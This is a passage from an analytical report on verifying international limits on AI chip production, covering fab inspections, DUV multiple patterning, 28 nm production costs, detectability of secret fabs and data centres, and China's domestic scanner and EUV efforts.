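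The threshold also should not depend on what a company calls its process. CXMT, China's main memory company, came under American export controls in 2022 because of how fine its circuits were. According to SemiAnalysis, a new calculation method in the 2023 rules put the same process just outside the limit, and CXMT also renamed it from 17 or 18.5 nm to 19 nm. A better threshold would combine cleanroom area with the presence of certain machines, such as any advanced DUV or EUV scanner, because inspectors can measure the area and look for the machines.

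Such a rule would cover much ordinary industry, since most of the world's several hundred fabs are mature. Inspecting 500 fabs every month would take 6,000 visits a year, while Baker reports that the IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. But inspectors could visit the 50 most capable fabs monthly and the rest once a year, which would take 1,050 visits. Each visit might need more people and time than a nuclear inspection, because a fab has hundreds of different machines.

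Even a firm that makes chips for washing machines would have to let foreigners inspect its production line, with little benefit to itself. Some governments would object to revealing fabs that make military chips. Governments have overcome such objections before. Nearly all states have disclosed their civilian nuclear plants, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, as Baker points out. Those governments thought the danger justified the intrusion, and governments would have to reach the same view about AI. Scher and Thiergart list tracking the chip supply chain among the measures that need substantial work in advance, so negotiators could not rely on setting it up in a crisis.

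Honest mistakes would make an undeclared fab weaker evidence of cheating. If 1 per cent of 500 legal fabs went undeclared through confusion or carelessness, there would be five innocent undeclared fabs. If there were also one secret AI fab, an inspector who found one of the six at random would have a one-in-six chance of having found the AI fab. A grace period for late declarations would remove most of the innocent cases. Checking the machines would also help, because an owner would be unlikely to forget to declare an EUV scanner.

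Inspectors who found an undeclared fab would therefore have good grounds to demand an explanation and immediate access, even before they knew what it made. Baker and colleagues describe increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence of a violation, from requests for clarification and focused investigations to temporary shutdowns of computing clusters and partial penalties. The equivalent of a shutdown for a fab would be stopping the production line while inspectors examined the masks and unfinished wafers.

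A declaration is of little use unless inspectors also get access to the plant. Cyprus Mail reported that seventeen months after declaring its plant at Isfahan, Iran had still not shown inspectors even the design.

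## Hiding production on older process nodes

An EUV scanner is probably the hardest machine for a secret fab to obtain, but a state can do without one if it accepts worse chips. It could use DUV scanners to make 7 nm-class chips, as Chinese companies already do openly. Or it could use the older 28 nm process, which companies have used since about 2011, and make many more chips to compensate for the poor performance of each one. The two options differ in cost and in the traces they leave.

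### How DUV scanners print 7 nm-class chips

One exposure on an advanced DUV scanner can, at best, print lines that repeat about every 80 nm, but a 7 nm-class chip needs some lines that repeat every 40 nm or less. Chipmakers print these finer lines with multiple patterning, which has two main forms.

The simpler form of multiple patterning splits a dense pattern between two masks. The scanner prints every other line, and an etching machine cuts those lines into a hard layer on the wafer. The fab then applies new resist, prints the missing lines in the gaps, and etches again. The second set of lines must land within a few nanometres of its intended position, or it may touch the first set and short the circuit.

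The other form, self-aligned patterning, avoids most of that risk:

1. The scanner prints lines at twice the final spacing.
2. A deposition machine covers the tops and sides of the lines with a thin film.
3. An etching machine removes the film from the flat surfaces, which leaves a thin wall on each side of every line.
4. A second etch removes the original lines. Two walls now stand where there was one line.
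5. The walls serve as a stencil for cutting the layer beneath.
6. Further exposures trim the lines wherever the circuit needs a gap.

Repeating steps 2 to 4 on the walls halves the spacing again, so after n rounds

final spacing = printed spacing / 2ⁿ

In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone processor that SMIC made on N+3, its newest 7 nm-class process. The fins that form the transistors were about 32 nm apart, which fits printing lines 128 nm apart and halving the spacing twice. The lowest layer of wiring, at 32.5 nm, also seems to need two halvings, while the next two layers, at 38 and 40 nm, need one. Ahmad and Wagner inferred these steps from the finished chip, so SMIC's recipe may differ.

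The calculated density, 113 million transistors per square millimetre, is good for a 7 nm-class process and slightly higher than the 108 million of TSMC's 6 nm process. TSMC's newer 3 nm process reaches about 224 million, according to Epoch AI.

### The cost in machine time and yield

*The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) think tank, says that a 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps. A fab without EUV has to expose the dozen or so most critical layers two to four times. AEI estimates that Chinese fabs therefore use 1.5 to 2 times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. Each extra exposure also requires more deposition, etching, cleaning and measurement.

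Each additional step can ruin a chip, and large chips are the most vulnerable. In an example from Epoch AI, if 70 per cent of Huawei's 137 mm² phone processors work, the same defect density would leave only 12 per cent of 800 mm² chips working. The 70 per cent is an assumption, but Huawei's move to smaller processors in its AI chips suggests that it has this problem. Its 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, combined two processors of about 665 mm² each, while the 2026 model, the Ascend 950, combines two of about 400 mm². On the same assumption, a wafer would yield enough working processors for about seven chips of the older design or 25 of the newer one.

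Actual yields may be lower. Tom's Hardware reports that about four in five of the AI chips SMIC makes for Cambricon, another Chinese designer, miss their targets, though Cambricon could sell some of the rejects as slower products. AEI cites a press report that SMIC's 5 nm process, which also relies on DUV, costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's and yields as little as 20 per cent.

### What SMIC and Huawei make this way

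Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Of these, 430,000 are 910Cs, some of which may contain processors that TSMC made before 2025, so not all of them are evidence of what DUV can do. The other 1.07 million are Ascend 950s, which have about half the performance of an H100, making them equivalent to roughly 540,000 H100s.

Other figures are lower. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported an earlier target for 2026 of up to 1.6 million processors, including those in stock, which is enough for up to 800,000 chips at two processors each. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) gives a target of about 750,000 for the main version of the Ascend 950, which Epoch AI uses in its estimate.

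Two American think tanks, CNAS and AEI, think this output could grow quickly and want tighter export controls. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) argues that older DUV scanners are a more urgent threat than China's attempts to build an EUV machine, because a country can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. It recommends stopping sales of immersion DUV scanners to all of China and ending maintenance of those already there. AEI recommends much the same, but the two arguments are not fully independent, since AEI takes its figure for China's share of ASML's DUV sales from CNAS.

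AEI calculates that Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion scanners in 2024, and that these could support "several million" 7 nm-class wafer starts, assuming each machine exposes at least 275 wafers an hour and never stops. Estimates of the fabs' actual capacity are far lower. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, or 540,000 a year. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), citing Nikkei, gives fewer than 20,000 a month for the whole country, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years.

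Epoch AI reaches a less alarming conclusion. It expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks that high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei more than processors do. The wafer figures also suggest that processors are not the main limit. At 50 good processors a wafer, 1.07 million Ascend 950s would take about 3,600 wafers a month, a small part of SMIC's capacity on either estimate.

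How Chinese companies compare with Nvidia matters for commercial competition, but much less for an arms-control agreement. They already make several hundred thousand H100-equivalents a year without EUV, which could be enough for a serious violation.

### A secret 7 nm line

At 25 Ascend 950s per wafer, matching 100,000 H100s in a year would take about 660 wafers a month. If only one processor in five worked, it would take about 1,150. An experienced 5 nm fab would need 167. The older process needs far more wafers, but the smallest practical line can make about 1,000 a month anyway, so a state would need roughly the same size of plant in either case.

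The line would not need many scanners either. Even if each wafer took 100 exposures, a scanner that handles 275 wafers an hour could expose 1,000 wafers in about 360 hours, or half a month. A careful state would want a second machine in case the first broke down. Two scanners are about 2 per cent of the number that AEI estimates Chinese companies bought in 2024.

CNAS says that ASML's immersion DUV scanners need maintenance that only ASML can provide, about every six months according to one expert, and that China's scanners would deteriorate significantly within a year without it. If so, a secret DUV fab would have to let in ASML's engineers or accept a falling yield. But Chinese fabs have upgraded older scanners without ASML's help, so they can probably do at least some of the maintenance themselves.

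More people are also learning the process. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing its two latest 7 nm-class processes to the Hua Hong group on the government's orders. CNews, a Russian technology site, relays a Reuters report that Hua Hong's subsidiary Huali plans to make a few thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026. With trained staff at a second company, the government could recruit from either one for a secret line, and inspectors would have to keep track of employees at both.

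### The penalty at 28 nm

No leading developer trains large models on 28 nm chips today, so any estimate has to start from old ones. By public accounts, Nvidia's largest 28 nm graphics processor, from 2015, had 8 billion transistors on 601 mm², ran at about 1 GHz and drew 250 watts. An H100 has 80 billion on 814 mm², runs at about 1.7 GHz and draws 700 watts. If a modern 28 nm design got as much work out of each transistor as the H100 does, then

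silicon needed = (98 / 13.3) × (1.7 / 1.0) ≈ 12.5 times as much

where the first ratio compares millions of transistors per square millimetre and the second compares speed. At the old chip's power per square millimetre, all that silicon would draw about six times as much electricity as an H100.

According to public accounts, Google's first AI chip, a 28 nm processor, performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second on at most 331 mm² of silicon while drawing up to 75 watts. Matching an H100 on the same kind of arithmetic with these chips would take nearly nine times the H100's silicon but only 2.3 times its power. However, Google's chip could only run models that were already trained. Multiplying together the power savings that TSMC has advertised for each generation from 28 to 5 nm gives a higher power ratio of about 12. Six times the power is therefore a reasonable middle estimate, with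 a wide range around it.

The table shows what it would take to match 100,000 H100s made in one year. It assumes 60 good H100-size chips per wafer at 28 nm, because manufacturers have had many years to improve the yield. The power figure for 7 nm comes from a Huawei system of 384 Ascend 910Cs, which by public accounts draws about 560 kilowatts and has the theoretical performance of roughly 300 H100s.

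| | 5 nm, experienced fab | 7 nm-class, DUV | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | 100,000 | 200,000 | 1.25 million |
| Wafers a month | 167 | 660–1,150 | about 1,700 |
| Data-centre power | 140 MW | about 200 MW | about 840 MW (320–1,700) |
| H100-equivalents on a 10 MW site | 7,000 | 5,000 | 1,200 |
| Number of 10 MW sites | 14 | 20 | 84 |

The 28 nm column understates the wafers a secret programme would need, because it assumes a chip design as good as Nvidia's. The Ascend 950 has almost as much processor silicon as an H100, at about four-fifths of the transistor density, but only half the performance. A 28 nm design with the same shortfall would need about 2,800 wafers a month.

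The one real advantage of the older process is that its chips could do without high-bandwidth memory. A chip with a twelfth of an H100's performance needs only about a twelfth of its memory bandwidth, and Nvidia's 2015 processor got more than that from ordinary graphics memory. Huawei is already making a similar compromise. Epoch AI believes half of Huawei's 2026 chips use a slower, more widely available kind of memory.

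But a training run has to keep all the chips working together, and this gets harder as their number grows. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Training on 1.25 million much slower chips would be harder still, so the penalty at 28 nm is probably larger than the table shows.

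### When the data centre becomes easier to find

A fab inside an existing chip plant may show nothing new from outside. A single data centre would then be easier to detect than the fab once it reached about 10 megawatts, the size at which satellites reliably detect data centres that nobody is trying to hide. A 10-megawatt data centre can run about 7,000 H100-equivalents with 5 nm chips, 5,000 with 7 nm-class chips and 1,200 with 28 nm chips.

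If the fab stands alone and draws 20 megawatts, the data centre draws more power than the fab at about twice those numbers. A line making 1,000 wafers a month would reach that point within a month on any of the three processes.

A state could divide the chips among smaller sites, but it would need 84 sites of 10 megawatts each for 28 nm chips, compared with 14 for 5 nm chips. If each site independently had a 5 per cent chance of discovery in a year, the chance of at least one being discovered that year would be 99 per cent with 84 sites and 51 per cent with 14.

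The state might instead hide the electricity use at one large site. SemiAnalysis claims that China has many multi-gigawatt substations at aluminium mills that it could convert to supply data centres in less than six months. One of these substations could easily supply 840 megawatts. But the state would have to stop smelting there or find more power, and satellites could see the new cooling equipment.

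How easily a state could hide production on older nodes depends on how much computing power it wants. The strictest proposed limit on training runs is 10²⁴ operations, which 80 H100s could perform in a year. Matching them at 28 nm would take 1,000 chips, made from 17 wafers and drawing less than a megawatt, and neither the fab nor the data centre would be easy to find. At the loosest proposed limit, 10²⁷ operations, the 28 nm chips would draw about 670 megawatts.

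### Could stacking make up for older processes?

Chipmakers can put one processor on top of another to fit more transistors in the same package. Huawei's version, LogicFolding, splits a circuit between two layers and joins them with very fine copper connections, which replace some of the long wires across the chip.

According to Epoch AI, Huawei says that its first stacked phone processor, due in 2026, is 54 per cent denser than the previous one and uses 41 per cent less power. Huawei also claims that by 2031 it will match the density of a 1.4 nm process. Ahmad and Wagner's measurements do not test these claims, because the processor they examined has only one layer. Ahmad and Wagner point out that Huawei calculates density by counting the transistors in every layer but dividing by the area of only one. By that method, an AMD chip due in 2026 would have 460 million transistors per square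 millimetre, compared with the 295 million that they calculate for Huawei's 2031 target.

Stacked AI processors are further away. TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper* reports that Huawei plans the first Ascend chip with LogicFolding for around 2030. In September 2026 Huawei said that its 2028 and 2029 models would use a new "Tao architecture", according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). It is unclear whether that includes stacked processors. Asia Times reports that several Chinese start-ups are also developing stacked chips. Two of them have finished designs and sent them for manufacture, but that doesn't show what yield or speed the chips will achieve.

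Heat is a serious obstacle to stacking AI processors, because the layers trap heat between them and an AI processor draws hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone processor. Low yield is another obstacle. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, about half of two-layer stacks of phone processors would work, compared with about 1 per cent of stacks of 800 mm² processors. Testing each processor before bonding would avoid much of that loss, but not failures in the bonding itself.

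Stacking would do little to shrink a secret fab, because a two-layer chip needs about as much silicon as two ordinary ones. It might shrink the data centre. If Huawei's claimed 41 per cent power saving applied in full to 28 nm AI chips, which is unlikely, power demand would fall from 840 megawatts to about 500, still more than three times what the H100s would need.

### Mature fabs as cover

The best argument for using an older process is the number of older fabs. By one public count from early 2024, China had 44 working fabs and another 22 under construction, mostly for mature processes. Enki AI's *SMIC’s AI Chip Strategy 2026*, which is a weak source, lists a 2021 plan for an SMIC fab to make 40,000 wafers a month at 28 nm and above. The 1,700 wafers a month in the table would be about 4 per cent of that fab's output. If they were divided among ten fabs of the same size, they would be less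 than half a per cent of each fab's output.

A state could make 28 nm AI chips by placing secret orders at legal fabs and recording them under false product names, so it would not need a secret production line. To detect this, inspectors would have to examine masks or finished wafers at dozens of plants that make chips for cars and appliances. More countries could try this, because several countries with no leading-edge industry have 28 nm fabs.

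A 7 nm line inside a mature fab would be somewhat easier to detect, because multiple patterning requires extra exposures, which the scanners log. A 28 nm wafer typically needs 40 to 50 exposures. If 5 per cent of a fab's wafers secretly received 100 exposures each instead of 45, the fab's average would rise from 45 to nearly 48. Inspectors could notice this 6 per cent increase if they knew exactly which products the fab made, but a change in product mix could cause one as large.

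### Many poor chips and many poor centrifuges

States that enriched uranium in secret also used poor machines. Pakistan's first centrifuges did only about a fortieth of the work of Urenco's newest. That penalty is much worse than the one for 28 nm chips, yet even a plant that uses poor centrifuges is small and needs little power. A state that uses simple centrifuges also avoids most of the foreign suppliers that might expose it, just as a state that uses an older chip process doesn't need ASML's EUV scanners.

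Inefficient centrifuges put a state at a disadvantage only while it is enriching uranium. The uranium is as useful in a bomb as uranium from better centrifuges, and the state can shut the plant after production. Chips made on older process nodes, however, use extra electricity for as long as they run. Over five years, 28 nm chips equivalent to 100,000 H100s would use about 31 terawatt-hours more than the H100s, nearly as much as Denmark uses in a year.

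## When a country makes its own chipmaking tools

Monitoring the companies that supply chipmaking equipment works largely because they are foreign. ASML knows where it has installed its scanners and has little reason to help a Chinese fab stay hidden. A Chinese toolmaker would have the same information, but the government under suspicion would control it. China is trying to replace its foreign suppliers, and it has made much more progress with some machines than others.

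### What inspectors would lose

A foreign toolmaker learns a lot about a fab even from an ordinary delivery. Hanwang Microelectronics is building a fab in Liaoning province to make sensors on 8-inch wafers. By November 2026 its second ASML scanner was in place and ASML was helping with the remaining work, according to iXBT's Russian article *Китай готовит новую фабрику микросхем* (2026). ASML therefore knows the model of each scanner, the fab's address and roughly when production will start. If the scanners were Chinese, no foreigner would need to know any of this.

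| Evidence | Imported tools | Home-made tools |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records | foreign companies keep them | companies under the state's control keep them |
| Customs data | cover every machine | cover only imported parts and materials |
| Installation and servicing | foreign engineers may visit the fab | only local engineers visit |
| Spare parts | foreign manufacturers see the orders | local manufacturers see most of the orders |
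| Photoresist | mostly foreign suppliers | the same, until local resist is good enough |
| Satellite images, power use, exhaust gases | available | available |
| Informants | fab staff, builders, foreign suppliers | fab staff, builders, local toolmakers |

Photoresist would probably remain an import for some time. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese suppliers have less than 1 per cent of the market for immersion DUV resist. But a small secret production line could hide its orders among those of China's legal fabs.

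Customs data become less useful even before imports stop. China's two main memory companies, CXMT and YMTC, have reportedly stockpiled enough ASML DUV scanners for three years of expansion (UDN, *陸製自製DUV首度進自家產線測試 華為扮演統籌者角色*, in Chinese). A scanner imported in 2025 could first be used in 2028, at an unknown location.

Export controls could speed up the loss of foreign witnesses. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would ban selling immersion DUV scanners to five Chinese chipmakers and servicing the ones they already have, Tom's Hardware reports. That would slow the fabs but also keep ASML's engineers out of them. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, thinks American controls may push Chinese fabs to work more closely with local toolmakers, UDN reports. Governments may have to choose between slowing China's chip industry and seeing what it is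 doing.

To restore some of what inspectors would lose, an agreement could place them in Chinese tool factories, where they could count the scanners and follow each one to a declared fab. This would work only if China declared all its tool factories. Otherwise, inspectors would have to find a secret tool factory as well as a secret fab.

### The Shenzhen EUV project

On 17 December 2025, Reuters published Potkin's *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West*, an investigation into a secret Chinese project to build an EUV scanner. Potkin reported that the team had completed a prototype in early 2025 in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Her main sources, two people with knowledge of the project, said the machine could generate EUV light but had not yet produced working chips.

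The prototype filled nearly an entire factory floor. After failing to make it as compact as ASML's scanners, the team made it many times larger to get more power. It lagged behind ASML's machines mainly because the researchers struggled to obtain optics like those Zeiss makes in Germany. A state research institute in Changchun got the EUV light into the prototype's optical system, but the optics still needed a lot of work.

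The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028. People close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

Former ASML engineers, many of them Chinese-born and recently retired, led the work. One recruit received a generous signing bonus and an identity card in a false name. Inside the compound, he recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases, and managers told him to call them by those names. Nobody outside was supposed to know what the staff were building or that they were there.

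Huawei coordinated a network of companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers. Its chip teams often slept at work and could not go home during the week. Huawei restricted phone use for the most sensitive work and kept teams apart, so few employees knew the scope of the project.

The project salvaged many of its parts from older ASML machines or bought them from ASML's suppliers through resale markets, sometimes using chains of intermediaries to hide the final buyer. It also used export-restricted parts from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, according to two sources. Canon said it was unaware of such reports, and Nikon declined to comment. About 100 recent graduates took apart and reassembled components from EUV and DUV machines. A camera over each desk recorded their work, and they earned bonuses when they succeeded.

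ASML says it has never sold an EUV scanner to a customer in China, so its sales records would not have revealed the project. The intermediaries resemble Khan's. Inspectors looking for similar projects would have to monitor the market in used parts, which is much harder than monitoring one manufacturer. Sellers were offering older ASML lithography equipment on a Chinese auction site as late as October 2025.

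### How well the secret held

The public learned about the prototype most of a year after its completion, but insiders talked at least two years before anyone expected it to make chips. That would be fairly good warning time for a fab, but the leak concerned one machine in a laboratory. The project could move its later machines somewhere else, and inspectors could not work out where just from knowing about the prototype.

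There were also public clues. Recruits included Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light-source technology, whose team at a Shanghai institute filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. In March 2025, the Changchun institute advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers with doctorates. Before that, Huawei had applied for a patent on a way to even out the light in an EUV scanner, according to DIGITIMES's *Huawei confirms breakthrough in EUV lithography process optimization*.

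Rumours were less reliable. In March 2025, Chinese media carried claims that Huawei would start trial production with its own EUV machine that year and mass production in 2026. All About Industries reported that a label on the supposed machine named the Changchun institute, which Reuters later linked to the prototype. According to Tom's Hardware, no primary source ever confirmed the production dates. An analyst in early 2025 would have had trouble separating the detail about the institute from the rest.

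What governments knew about the prototype is not public. The US State Department told Reuters that it had strengthened enforcement of export controls, and the Dutch defence ministry described plans to screen staff at research institutions, but neither said whether it had known about the prototype. Dutch intelligence had warned in April 2025 that China was recruiting employees of high-tech companies, so it knew at least about the method. According to Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025), one prominent China watcher suggested that the case was a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities. That may be unfair, since an agency watching the project would have had good reason to keep quiet.

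The case gives a very rough estimate of how often people leak. If 3,000 engineers worked on the project for six years, the length of the wider government initiative, at least two people talked to Reuters in 18,000 person-years of work, or one for every 9,000. At that rate, the chance of a leak over five years would be about 43 per cent for a pilot fab with 1,000 staff and 15 per cent for a centrifuge plant with 300. The true rate could be much lower, because nobody can count the projects that never leaked, or higher, because many of the engineers probably didn't know enough to reveal anything.

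These figures depend on the sources having spoken without permission. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks China may publicise prototypes partly to persuade the United States that US restrictions are pointless, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. He was talking about open announcements, but if the Reuters leak had a similar purpose, the case is weak evidence of whether China can keep such a project secret.

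### Chinese DUV scanners

China is much closer to making its own DUV scanners. It already uses older "dry" models, which have no water between the lens and the wafer. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) says its dry scanners have helped make more than 10 million wafers at leading Chinese chipmakers, according to *China’s SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE* in the state-run Global Times. These machines suit older chips and the coarser layers of newer ones. A secret 7 nm line would also need immersion scanners.

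In July 2026, Reuters reported that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had begun mass-producing immersion scanners. Aishengna has no website and has disclosed nothing about its work, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026). Company records nevertheless show that it was founded in August 2023, has 7 billion yuan of registered capital and belongs to two state-owned shareholders. Company and recruitment records together show that it shares an address with Yuliangsheng, a toolmaker connected to SiCarrier. A government that wanted to hide a toolmaker from treaty inspectors could presumably keep it out of the public register.

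In September, the Financial Times reported on Yuliangsheng, which had co-developed an immersion scanner that SMIC and Huawei were testing, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). The scanner is eventually meant to make AI chips, but the tests were on simpler ones, and SMIC still relied on ASML for production. According to Stanciuc's *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (2026), Bernstein's Lin describes Huawei's role as project management for an effort that involves thousands of suppliers and customers.

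The Financial Times also reported that the machine has Zeiss projection lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Sources suggested the lenses could have come from China's second-hand market. If so, Yuliangsheng's output depends on how many used lenses it can find, at least until a Chinese supplier can replace them. Huawei has invested in a lens maker, Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, and in RSLaser, a Beijing company that makes DUV light sources. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* says China's new immersion scanners still use critical foreign parts, mostly Japanese. Monitoring lens and laser makers could therefore still reveal something about nominally Chinese scanners.

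Outsiders don't agree on how many machines China is making. The Financial Times gave 12 by the end of 2026, while Reuters gave about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The two reports may describe the same programme, because Aishengna has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng. Reuters expected the first deliveries during 2026, but DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported at the end of July that five machines had already arrived. By contrast, ASML's shipment figures are public, and it shipped 131 immersion scanners in 2025.

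A secret fab needs very few scanners, so even five could matter, though they would hardly affect ASML's business. Suppose the Chinese scanner exposes 90 wafers an hour, about a third of the rate given earlier for ASML's, and runs 500 hours a month. A line making 1,000 wafers a month, each exposed 100 times, would then need three scanners. Even the lowest estimate of China's output in 2026 would cover that, provided the scanners can align layers well enough for 7 nm-class chips. Two accounts of the Financial Times report differ on whether they can, and neither gives a yield. UDN says SMIC has tested Yuliangsheng's scanner and used multiple patterning to make 7 nm chips, but TrendForce mentions only tests on simpler chips.

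### Chinese EUV light sources and scanners

Yu Chengdong, who runs Huawei's consumer-device business, told foreign journalists on 29 September 2026 that China was developing EUV equipment but still depended on DUV. He did not say how far the work had got or give a timetable. Huawei posted a summary of his remarks on 6 October, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为余承东* (2026).

A week later, on 14 October, a start-up called Langdao Silex exhibited a prototype EUV light source in Shanghai but did not switch it on. The company claims more than 15 watts of EUV light, continuous operation for over 100 hours and 90 per cent Chinese components, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. A Korean article by 배, *中 EUV 광원 시제품 국산화율 90%…양산까지 3~5년*, takes the same performance figures from the company's website, so nobody has independently confirmed them. Mass production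 is reportedly three to five years away.

The Tribune reports that commercial scanners need roughly 500 watts. The gap is probably larger than it looks. Tom's Hardware suspects that Langdao measured its light at the plasma, whereas ASML measures it after a mirror has collected and focused it, when much has been lost. Langdao's other figures fit this suspicion, since a 1,000-watt laser with the claimed efficiency of just over 2 per cent would produce about 20 watts at the plasma.

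Another start-up, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million in November 2026 to improve its own light source. The company says its prototype is already good enough for inspecting chips and developing photoresist, according to the Russian article *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (iXBT, 2026).

Besides a light source, a scanner needs mirrors smooth almost to the atom and stages that move the wafer and mask in step to within a few nanometres. The Shenzhen prototype is more significant than either start-up's machine because it combines a light source with optics. But volume production would require many such scanners to run reliably for months.

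Forecasts can differ without contradicting each other because they are about different stages. The project's insiders expect working chips from the prototype around 2030. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* predicts that China will make commercial-scale EUV machines in the late 2030s and immersion DUV machines in the mid-2030s. Korean experts doubt that China can build a viable EUV scanner within a decade. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercially available chips in 2019, and the same pace would take China to 2043. But China isn't "starting from zero", as the chip analyst Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer, says in Daily Sabah's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). It should be faster than ASML because it can study machines that already work.

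CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* argues for discounting Chinese announcements because heavy state funding produces a flurry of projects, many of them duplicates, and traps money in ventures that have political support but don't work. That is a good reason to doubt the commercial dates, but it is less reassuring about a secret fab, because a wasteful programme can still produce one working machine.

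The commercial dates are also a poor guide to when a secret fab could start, because it could use a much slower scanner. ASML's standard scanners expose about 160 wafers an hour with roughly 250 watts. If speed falls in proportion to power, a scanner with Langdao's 15 watts would expose about ten an hour. Making 100,000 H100-size chips a year takes 167 wafers a month with 14 EUV layers each, which that scanner could expose in about 240 hours. If only 5 of the 15 watts remained once the light was focused, the job would take the whole month. A light source that is useless to TSMC could therefore be just about good enough for a secret fab, if the state had the rest of the scanner.

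### Scanners compared with centrifuges

Many more countries could build centrifuges in secret than could build scanners. Kemp's long list of small, independent centrifuge programmes has no equivalent in advanced lithography.

| | Basic centrifuge | EUV scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Parts in each machine | about 100 | more than 100,000 |
| Firms | a few workshops | 5,100 suppliers to ASML |
| People developing it | 6 to 15 technical staff in small programmes | thousands of engineers in China's project |
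| Machines in a small plant | 1,000 to 3,000 | 1, plus about 200 other machines |

A plant with 3,000 centrifuges contains about 300,000 parts, only about three times as many as one scanner. But the centrifuge parts come in about 100 types, and a workshop that has learned to make one type can make thousands of copies. A scanner has far more types of part, and many of them require a specialist company to make.

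A state secretly building one or two crude machines would need fewer suppliers than the 5,100 firms in ASML's network, and it could use secondhand parts. Even so, the Shenzhen project involved thousands of people.

If a state makes its own chipmaking tools, inspectors can no longer get information from foreign suppliers, but the state's large domestic toolmaking industry is hard to hide. The comparison with centrifuges is most accurate once that industry exists, because China could then divert a few machines to a secret fab without having to develop them in secret.

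### A second supply chain, or no large fab at all

In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. One way is losing track of new chips, which he considers difficult to reverse. He argues that tracking is practical today because production is concentrated, and that it would be substantially harder if the supply chain became more diffuse. He still thinks tracking new production is considerably easier than finding chips that companies have already sold.

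China's toolmakers are good evidence that the supply chain is becoming less concentrated, but not that it will spread to many countries. A complete Chinese chain would give the world two concentrated chains, which inspectors could cover if both sides let them in. If China refused, more inspectors at ASML would not help. Barnett's short discussion of chip production does not separate these cases or say how much diffusion would be too much.

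He also raises the possibility of making AI chips without a massive fab, but calls it speculative and unlikely in the near term. He argues that chipmaking is among the most complex industrial processes ever developed, and that new methods have historically taken decades to mature. EUV, for example, took decades. But this history is weaker evidence about a state that needs only a few chips and doesn't care what they cost.

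Writing circuits directly with a beam of electrons is the obvious candidate, because it needs neither a scanner nor masks. Research laboratories have done it for decades, and CSIS discusses a heavily advertised Chinese machine called Xizhi, which it expects to have little commercial success. The drawback is speed:

writing time = dose × area written / beam current

A 10-nanoampere electron beam delivering a typical dose of 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre takes about 11 hours to cover half the area of an H100 for one layer. Writing the 14 layers that TSMC would print with EUV takes more than six days per chip. Two machines could write those layers for 80 chips in a year, enough to reach the strictest proposed training limit if every chip works. The state would need about 1,800 machines to write them for 100,000 chips in a year. The multi-beam machines that chipmakers use to write masks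 are roughly 100 times faster, so the state would need only about 18 of them. However, they are designed for mask patterns four times larger than the circuits on the chip, and very few companies make them.

Canon sells a machine that presses the pattern into the resist like a stamp. It can reportedly make very fine lines and uses much less power than an EUV scanner, but chipmakers have not yet widely adopted it for processors. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing want to generate EUV light with a particle accelerator. Tom's Hardware reports that the accelerator's ring would be 100 to 150 metres around, which would make a fab bigger.

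All these methods replace only the scanner, so the fab would still need nearly everything else. Japanese researchers have shrunk the whole production line in a project called Minimal Fab, whose machines are about 30 centimetres wide and need no cleanroom. But by public accounts its circuits are far coarser than those in an AI chip, and its half-inch wafers are too small to hold one H100.
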